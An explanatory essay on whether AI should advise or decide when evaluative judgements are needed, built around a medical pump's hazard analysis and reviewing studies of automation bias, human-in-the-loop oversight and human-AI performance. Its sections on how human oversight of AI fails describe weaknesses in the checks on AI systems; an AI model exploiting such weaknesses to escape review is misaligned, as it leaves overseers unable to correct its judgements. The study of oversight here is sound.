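# Human accountability when AI makes evaluative judgements: AI as adviser and AI as decision-maker

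## What separates an AI that advises from one that decides?

Professionals in many fields judge whether something is good enough. A safety engineer judges whether a hazard analysis is adequate, a radiologist reads a scan, an auditor weighs evidence, and a referee assesses a manuscript. AI systems now do parts of this work, and an organisation that uses them has to choose between two designs. In decision support, the AI supplies findings or a recommendation, and a person makes the judgement that takes effect. An autonomous evaluator is an AI whose judgement takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. Many of the newer tools are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. Researchers use the term LLM-as-a-judge for an LLM that grades or criticises a piece of work against stated criteria, and the term covers both designs.

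### Judgements and calculations

An evaluative judgement is a finding that something meets, or fails to meet, a standard that takes expertise to apply. Some questions about an infusion pump, which feeds fluids such as drugs into a hospital patient at a controlled rate, need such a judgement, and others need only calculation. Flow accuracy is of the second kind. A technician runs the pump into a measuring vessel, weighs what comes out and compares the result with the specification. If two technicians disagree, they can repeat the test.

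The pump's hazard analysis lists the ways the pump could hurt someone, with the causes of each. The US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives pages of examples in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, including air in the line, a key that registers twice and enters the wrong dose, and "free flow", in which the drug runs into the patient unchecked. The guidance recommends that manufacturers present their safety information as a safety assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the device is acceptably safe for its stated use. The manufacturer has to show that the causes of each hazard are "adequately addressed". No instrument measures that, so somebody who knows pumps and wards has to decide whether the list is complete enough and the controls good enough. Two competent people can disagree about this even if neither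 has made a calculation error.

Assessing risk with numbers still requires judgement. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a study of a syringe pump, explains that the international standard ISO 14971 combines the probability of a harm with its severity and compares the resulting risk with criteria for what is acceptable. Combining the figures is a calculation, but estimating how likely a tired nurse is to make a rare mistake and deciding what risk is acceptable are judgements.

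Checking a document against a requirement can take expert judgement even when it looks like counting, so a language model that does this differs from a calculator in more than its randomness. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured how often models change their answers. Suzuki sent 70 requests to fourteen commercial deployments of seven models, five times on each of two days. Each request was to label documents about a blood glucose meter Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine against a single requirement. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label between identical requests. One requirement called for at least two meters in a study and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs, a model answered Satisfied once, Not satisfied once and Cannot determine three times. The Satisfied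 and Not satisfied answers rested on different studies in the same document, and it takes an expert to work out which study the requirement was about.

Suzuki then built a system that returned identical output every time by controlling how the model ran. Repeatability is therefore a solvable engineering problem, but it is separate from accuracy, because a perfectly repeatable system can give the same wrong finding every time.

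### Answering for a mistake

Suppose an engineer signs a hazard analysis that overlooks a cause of free flow, and a patient dies of an overdose. This raises three different questions, and people commonly use the word "responsible" for all of them.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a judgement and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The engineer has that duty because her name is on the form. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, which usually requires control over the outcome and knowledge of what one was doing. If a supplier had hidden failed valve tests from her, she would still have to explain herself to the inquiry, but few people would blame her. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm, and in many countries the manufacturer could owe the patient's family money even if nobody there was at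 fault.

### One hazard analysis, five arrangements

Suppose a manufacturer has finished the hazard analysis for a new hospital pump, and the analysis needs approval before it goes to the regulator. It omits what happens when staff mount the pump much higher than the point where the drug enters the patient, so that gravity pulls the drug through, even though the FDA's guidance lists this cause. Approving the analysis would be a mistake. The regulator might catch the omission later, but the question here is who inside the company could have stopped the approval. The reviewer is the professional who examines a case, with or without AI, and signs the result. In this example, the reviewer is a safety engineer.

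In the first arrangement, the AI only formats the file. The engineer reads the whole analysis and decides, and she is the one who could have stopped the approval. The software can still do damage, for instance by dropping a row from a table. Safety standards address this through tool qualification, the process of establishing that engineers can rely on a software tool for a given task.

In the second, the AI lists possible gaps. If pump height is on the list, the engineer has a prompt she would not otherwise have had. If it is missing, she can still find it herself, though a long, tidy list may draw her attention towards what is on it. LLM tools already go further and draft the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of work as the model supplying breadth and the engineer supplying judgement. The paper's own tool also will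 not produce a PDF or an email while its automatic checks show errors, unless the engineer enters a reason, which the tool stores word for word. Those checks look for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards, so a well-written analysis that never mentions pump height could pass them all.

When the AI recommends approval and the engineer signs, her formal role is the same as in the first arrangement. Nothing happens without her signature, so she could have stopped the approval. But she now starts from an answer, perhaps with thirty other files waiting, and she may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

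In the fourth arrangement, the AI approves and the engineer has, say, two days to veto. She can stop a mistake only if she looks at the file in time. If she is ill that week, the approval stands, and the AI has acted as an autonomous evaluator for that file, whatever the procedure manual calls it. A late veto may or may not help, depending on whether the action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from whether a human must approve the action, which depends on the system's design rather than on the action itself. The company can withdraw an approval from its database in a minute, but it cannot withdraw a dose that has already been given.

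When the AI approves a pump alone, nobody can stop a mistaken approval as it is made. The people who might have prevented it acted earlier, when they chose the system, tested it and set its limits. An auditor who samples old approvals may find the mistake later, which can help prevent the same mistake with other pumps, but is useful for this one only if it has not yet reached a ward.

### Gates and switches

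Engineers have long described such sequences as levels of automation, a tradition that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. The framework itself uses a newer scale by Feng and colleagues, which names levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action, while further up the scale the system contacts an approver only when a specified risk needs approval. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also adopts: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to people. The list of gaps automates some of the analysis, the recommendation extends automation to selecting a decision, and under the veto arrangement the AI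 also carries the decision out.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the step from level 5 to level 6 of the ten-level scale is a difference in kind, not just in degree. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. The paper calls the human at level 5 a gate and the human at level 6 a switch. A gate is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A switch is corrective, meaning that the process produces its decision by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. The gate arrangement is usually called human in the loop, where a person must act on each case before the result takes effect, and the switch arrangement is called human on the loop. They differ in what happens if the person does nothing, so the pump's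 file stays on the engineer's desk in the third arrangement and goes out approved in the fourth.

A signature on an AI's advice shows at least that somebody acted, whereas the absence of a veto on an AI's decision could mean that the person read it carefully or that they were away. Baum and Laux grant that a watchful person who decides not to intervene has done something valuable, since they would have resisted a defective output, but that person made no causal difference to the output that went through.

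Corrective control also varies in timing. A person can watch decisions as they happen, review them periodically after they have taken effect, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience. For example, the company might forbid the AI to approve any pump with a new delivery mechanism. Only the first kind of control lets a person stop a particular approval, though a weekly review can also catch a faulty one if the company has not yet released it.

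A gate is not necessarily safer than a switch. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become, so an engineer who clicks "approve" on everything counts as fully in the loop even though she oversees nothing. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. They think a prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Small companies will often have to give both sign-off and oversight to one engineer, who then checks a process she is part of. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem and suggest adding a second, independent person who looks at patterns across many cases, and software that shows the engineer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

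### Autonomy and impact

How much human control a task needs depends also on what a mistake would cost. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, combine the two in a grid for LLMs used in engineering. One axis is autonomy:

- Level 0, assisted: the model improves material that the user gives it.
- Level 1, guided: the model proposes and the user must confirm.
- Level 2, supervised: the model does the task while a person monitors and intervenes when necessary.
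- Level 3, fully automated: the output goes straight into use.

The other axis is impact. Low-impact errors have minimal or reversible consequences, medium-impact errors can spread into later engineering steps, and high-impact errors can have severe consequences for safety, reliability or compliance. The twelve cells fall into four classes of risk, from minimal to high. Otten and colleagues adapt this approach from safety standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, using impact in place of severity and autonomy in place of how far a person can still control the outcome.

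The paper works through two cases. The first is a tool that checks written requirements for clarity and consistency and suggests rewording that the user must approve. It is at level 1 with medium impact, and the paper classes it as low risk. The second is a system that tells people with little legal knowledge whether a law applies to them. It is at level 3 with high impact and high risk, and its users cannot check the answer. The paper suggests that a legal expert may have to come back into the process.

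The pump's hazard analysis shows where the grid is coarse. Formatting belongs at level 0, the veto arrangement at level 2 and the AI acting alone at level 3. But the list of gaps and the recommendation to approve both fall at level 1, because the engineer must confirm both. The grid therefore doesn't distinguish a tool that widens what she looks at from one that gives her the answer. The low rating for the requirements checker also assumes that, with the user in charge, "potential deviations are detected immediately". Otten and colleagues offer no data for this claim about human behaviour, and they say the framework still needs validation.

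In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that takes a similar approach to medical devices containing generative AI. In its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the paper's two axes as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be.

### Authority on paper

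The FDA also uses AI as an adviser in its own work. In December 2025 it gave all its employees access to agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) lists pre-market reviews, the kind of review a pump's safety case goes through, among the uses. By the agency's count, more than 70% of staff already used Elsa, an LLM tool for jobs such as writing and summarising reports. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*, the agency told the news site Stat that the agents will not make regulatory decisions or replace human judgement. A person therefore still decides, but it is unclear how much of the file she will have read and how much she will know only through a summary.

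The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected cases in which people had formal authority over a decision but an automated system had the real influence. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for them. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. On its own, this is weak evidence that the tool had the real influence, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

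Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many passed them without reading them because management wanted volume.

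People can also influence decisions without reviewing individual cases. An engineer who wrote the rule that no pump with a new delivery mechanism may be approved automatically may prevent more bad approvals than a colleague who signs forty recommendations a day.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the person needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers formally had a means of intervening, but in some offices they were not really free to override the system. Where people lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. Under that rule, if the pump manufacturer's engineer nearly always signs what the AI recommends because the AI recommended it, the company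 would have to control the third arrangement as strictly as the fifth.

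## Why should a person make the final judgement?

The pump manufacturer could avoid the problem of a reviewer who signs whatever the AI recommends by dropping the reviewer and letting the AI approve hazard analyses alone. People who object to that give five reasons:

1. Only people and organisations can answer for a judgement (moral).
2. The reviewer knows things about the case that the model does not (empirical).
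3. A second judge, who works differently from the first, catches errors (empirical).
4. Anyone whom the judgement affects needs a person to challenge (mostly moral).
5. Expertise survives only if people use it (empirical).

The case for having the AI advise and a person make the judgement that takes effect rests on both moral and empirical claims. No experiment can refute the moral claims, but the empirical ones could turn out to be false, or to be true of radiology and false of hazard analysis.

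Toro-Tobon (2026) writes in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but considers this a poor safeguard. According to the Social Science Research Council, unions and labour advocates also want laws that require a human in the loop, because workers could otherwise lose their jobs. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call keeping a person involved to protect jobs a "warm body" role. It is one of nine reasons they list for involving a person in an automated decision, and it applies whether or not that person improves the decision.

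### Someone to answer and someone to challenge

An LLM can write an explanation of why it found a hazard analysis adequate, but it cannot lose a licence or pay a fine. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, found that accountability affected how they used LLMs. One software engineer was content for a model to make suggestions, and explained, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." Interviewees became hesitant when a model was more like a teammate, because they could no longer say who was responsible for the outcome. Teams that could not settle this often did not use the LLM, even when they thought it might improve their work.

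The engineer is right that it is unfair to make someone answer for a judgement that was never really hers. But this shows only that whoever answers for a judgement should also make it, not that an individual has to answer for each file. A company can answer for an approval that no employee looked at, just as it answers for a faulty valve that a machine cut.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that affected people need someone to challenge. On the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, and human involvement is in itself a form of respect. No data could refute this idea, but the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls it "neo-Luddite". It also applies more strongly to judging a job applicant than to judging a pump's hazard analysis, because a document has no dignity.

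On the weaker version, a person is useful because she can hear about unusual circumstances, give reasons and change her mind. This applies to the pump, because if a patient dies, the family will want to ask somebody why the company accepted the analysis. But that person need not have made the original judgement, so a company could let the AI decide and appoint someone to handle complaints. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that a right to human review afterwards puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. This is a good objection to relying on appeals, but a reviewer inside the company may be no easier for the family to reach. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that debates about oversight centre on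 the professional who uses the system and neglect whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

Researchers can test one part of this claim, that people accept decisions more readily when a human takes part. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which a legal decision seemed less legitimate to people the more AI was involved, though the origin of the data mattered far more to them than who or what decided. A decision can also seem legitimate without being so. For example, a reviewer may reassure people by inventing a plausible reason for a decision she doesn't understand.

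### What the reviewer might add

Doctors tend to stress context. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, want "technologies that make good doctors even better" rather than replacements for them. An article from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in negligence claims, argues more specifically that AI "cannot fully understand the human dimensions of care", meaning a patient's values, preferences and context (republished by Medical Brief). Crootof and colleagues describe a system that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can correct the estimate. Similarly, a safety engineer might know that one hospital mounts its pumps unusually high.

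A company could test this by writing down everything the engineer knows about the case and giving it to the AI. If the AI then judged as well as she did, her advantage would have come from information anyone could have typed in. The claim would also fail if her adjustments for context made judgements worse overall. Crootof and colleagues warn that too much tailoring sacrifices the consistency that makes an algorithm attractive. Even the Medical Protection Society's author expects language models to get better at adapting to context, and thinks autonomous AI in health care may be coming.

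Engineers put more weight on how the two judges differ, as in Tetteh and colleagues' split between the model's breadth and the engineer's judgement. A second judge helps less the more the two overlook the same things. If the AI misses one gap in ten and the engineer misses one in five, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one gap in fifty. If she misses every gap the AI misses, both still miss one in ten, and her review adds nothing. An engineer who starts from the AI's list of gaps is probably somewhere in between.

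Crootof and colleagues describe what can happen without a second judge. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. A later audit found that it was wrong 93% of the time. When a human reviewer was involved, 44% of the accusations were wrong. Human review may have reduced errors, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and a 44% error rate is still high.

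A better test would be to plant known flaws in a set of hazard analyses and count how many the AI misses alone and how many the AI and the engineer miss together. The count should include any correct findings that the engineer overturns. If the pair does no better than the AI alone, the claim is false for that kind of work. Green interprets the experiments as showing that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases.

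The worry about expertise goes back at least to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which Green and Crootof et al. both cite. Automating part of a job can make the remaining part harder while the skills it needs deteriorate. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) found that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate, and that they were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance.

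The need to maintain human expertise does not clearly favour using AI as an adviser. An engineer who spends her days reading recommendations is not practising hazard analysis, even if she makes every final judgement. The company might preserve her skills better by having her analyse one pump in ten from scratch and letting the AI approve the rest. If engineers who worked that way for two years found as many planted flaws as engineers who reviewed every case, maintaining expertise would not depend on a person making every final judgement.

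### If the AI judges better

Price, one of the three law professors behind *Humans in the Loop*, is much keener on medical AI than the other two. A footnote in the article records that Crootof considers his view "Pollyannaish, techno-utopian". In 2019 he argued that physicians make many mistakes and often won't improve on what the AI does. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) adds that research shows physicians are poorly prepared for the burden of oversight. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price proposes that for now hospitals give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles and train them for the work. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that works without constant clinician oversight.

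Giving a person the final say can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose an AI and an engineer each judge whether hazard analyses for medical pumps are adequate, and her verdict stands when they disagree. The AI gets 2 in 100 wrong, and the engineer gets 6 in 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, then over 10,000 analyses she will correct the AI 188 times and wrongly overrule it 588 times, leaving 600 mistakes instead of 200. If they tend to make mistakes on the same analyses, there will be fewer corrections and fewer wrongful overrulings, but the difference will still be 400. Some of the extra mistakes keep good pumps from patients who need them, and others put dangerous pumps on wards. The engineer can improve on the AI only if she can tell which disagreements to insist on and defers to the AI in the rest.

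*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, notes that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that many participants in the studies had never used advanced generative AI and that the tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Some resistance to AI judgement may be prejudice. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022) reviews a law professor's article of the same name, which proposes keeping people who are biased against machines out of the loop. The reviewer, who has long promoted humans and AI working together, is wary of excluding people by default.

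The company could let the engineer block the AI's approvals but not overturn its rejections. She could then never let through a pump that the AI had rejected, and her mistakes would cause delays rather than overdoses. This may work for a pump if hospitals already have a safe alternative. It is harder to apply in medicine, where errors in either direction can often cause harm. Toro-Tobon imagines an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Following the AI could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, while overriding it could delay treatment for cancer.

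A more serious difficulty is finding out whether the AI judges better. If the AI and a doctor disagree about a scan, a biopsy may eventually show who was right. No comparable test shows whether a pump's hazard analysis was adequate, because a pump with a poor analysis may never hurt anyone. The company could compare the AI's findings with those of a panel of experts, which might show that the AI is better than a typical engineer, but not that it is better than the panel. The argument for letting the better judge decide is therefore much stronger where the right answer later becomes known.

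Green, a critic of government algorithms, accepts part of this view. He would let an algorithm make decisions mostly or entirely on its own where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he notes that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Where discretion is essential, he would keep people in charge even if the algorithm is trustworthy, because algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual cases. That reason applies better to the risk scores he was writing about than to an LLM, which can read a description of an unusual case and respond to it. But discretion also involves weighing conflicting goals. An alarm that prevents some overdoses may sound so often that nurses start to ignore it, and someone has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it. Being more accurate doesn't by itself give the AI the standing to make that decision.

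### If a signature secures nothing

A company that lets the AI decide is still accountable for the pump. Some critics of human oversight think the organisation should be accountable even if an engineer signs every file.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concludes that people cannot reliably oversee these algorithms, and that requiring them to do so makes matters worse by falsely reassuring people about bad algorithms and shifting blame to front-line staff. An agency can also promote an algorithm, then play down its role when criticised. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers receive, then responded to criticism by describing it as a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

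Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. He argues that if the court did not trust COMPAS enough to let it change sentences, the court should have kept the tool out of sentencing.

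Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, but they think lawmakers add people to algorithmic systems carelessly. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that people handle context better than an algorithm does and adds a person, without asking how the two will affect each other. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff had the authority to act and were trying to do the right thing, but they uncovered the reactor core, partly because an instrument showed an open valve as closed. An engineer who knows a pump only through an AI's summary could be misled in the same way. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do and to regulate the whole system, including its interface and the organisation around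 it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without evidence of what the person contributes. Robotics has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller and instructions go back to the machine. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information but doesn't normally expect you to act. Wilson and colleagues think "human in the loop" blurs this difference. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and whether anyone has measured it.

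*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) describes human oversight in health care as more symbolic than protective, and attributes this to time pressure and institutional constraints as well as automation bias. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary whose conditions for real oversight are similar to the EDPS's, but also include time to assess the system's outputs. A hospital can control whether doctors have that time, which is a good reason to hold the hospital accountable as well as the doctor.

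Financial regulators have moved in a similar direction because firms want to use AI on a large scale. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that the human-in-the-loop approach was failing. Firms that pay for reviewers have an interest in saying so, however. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In June, Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reported that the Board had since invited comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers.

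Later that month, in the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), one of the Bank's deputy governors, doubted that firms could realistically keep a person in the loop for everything their AI agents do. She was discussing agents that trade and make payments, which could take an enormous number of actions, whereas a manufacturer with thirty hazard analyses to approve can have someone read them.

Organisational accountability also doesn't ensure that anyone can explain why a particular analysis was accepted. If the AI alone approved the pump, the manufacturer could tell a dead patient's family how it had tested the AI and which manager had authorised its use. It could not tell them why anyone at the company had thought this analysis was adequate, because nobody had considered it. Whether the company owes the family such an explanation is a moral question that better controls would not settle.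 The engineer's signature wouldn't guarantee an explanation either, because she might have signed without considering the analysis.

Green does not want algorithms to run without people. He would make a government agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, then publish the justification and win public approval before going ahead. An agency that planned to rely on human overseers would first have to show that they could do the job, through experiments with lay people and then with the professionals who would use the system.

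## Do human reviewers improve on the AI's judgement?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, many of them with doctors. Most compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't, which shows whether the AI improves human judgement. Far fewer also test the AI alone, and only those can show whether people improve the AI's judgement.

### When the AI is wrong

A reviewer with the final say can improve accuracy only by correcting the AI's mistakes, so the most important cases are those where its advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating presented as an AI system's. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and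 wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. It is hard to say how far this result applies in a clinic. The AI gave ten correct suggestions in a row, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust it. It then got three in ten wrong, which gave them more reason for suspicion than a hospital's system probably would. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms the AI got wrong without its help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation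 or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as evidence that needs confirming.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median reader's sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so some may never have formed a judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's.

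Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested 44 physicians who had taken such training and could choose whether to consult a large language model. Those given some erroneous recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free ones.

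A published reply to the trial objected that bad information misleads people whatever its source. This is a fair objection to calling the effect "automation" bias, because the trial compared wrong advice from an AI with right advice from an AI, not with the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. But the objection doesn't help a company that relies on a reviewer to catch wrong advice. She fails just as badly whether she is too trusting of machines or of everything she reads.

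The most encouraging evidence comes from cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), two general cardiologists assessed the records of each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. One worked alone and the other had help from AMIE, an experimental LLM-based medical system from Google. Specialists who did not know which assessments were aided found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the aided ones. Important content was missing from 37.4% of the unaided assessments and 17.8% of the aided ones.

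AMIE sometimes hallucinated, stating things with no basis in the records. The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee the model usually identify its hallucinations. Their figures can't quite establish that, because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports and so leaves out any hallucination that a cardiologist believed. Some of these undetected hallucinations may be among the errors that the specialists found in the aided assessments.

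These results are compatible with the mammogram study, because an AI can help doctors on average and still mislead them when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong, whereas the cardiology trial averaged over all the advice, most of which was good. Large screening trials also show the average benefit. Sánchez describes Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two people. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It also reduced reading work by 44%, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors with AI found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

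None of this shows that the doctors improved on the AI. The cardiology trial reports no scores for AMIE working alone, and MASAI compared two ways of reading mammograms that both involved people.

### The pair against the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They call it augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than either the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly concern AI as an adviser.

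Across the experiments, pairing a person with an AI produced augmentation, meaning that the pair beat the person alone, but not synergy, which would require the pair to beat the better of the two. The differences were measured in Hedges' g, which divides each difference in performance by the spread of the scores so that experiments with different scoring can be combined. On average, the pair beat the person alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23, a small one. The pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

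In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, but people working with it beat that score on only one. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, hardly better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

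Most of those experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures. The pattern held across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pair beat the person alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35. However, only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, and the shortfall shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight outliers. They checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. Pairs also did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

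A company can't base its decision on these averages alone. The "better of the two" is whichever did better in the experiment, and a manufacturer that has never tested its AI or its engineers doesn't know which of them that would be. The experiments were also short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Pairs did relatively better in those conditions, especially if the AI also gave explanations, but the estimate is uncertain and no experiment had varied only the feedback.

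If Berger and colleagues are right, real professionals could do better than the participants in these studies, provided they find out when they were wrong. Safety engineers seldom find out, so an engineer could review AI findings for a decade and learn little about when to overrule them.

### Doctors with language models

The medical experiment that people cite most often in this debate took place in late 2023 and is already dated. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual resources. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

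Many of the physicians may never have received good advice from GPT-4, rather than receiving it and rejecting it. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model's solo runs and gave it the whole case. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and five of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had never used it before. Goh and colleagues also warn against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician, because doctors had selected and summarised the information in the cases. Good performance on these summaries does not show that the model could have obtained the facts from a patient.

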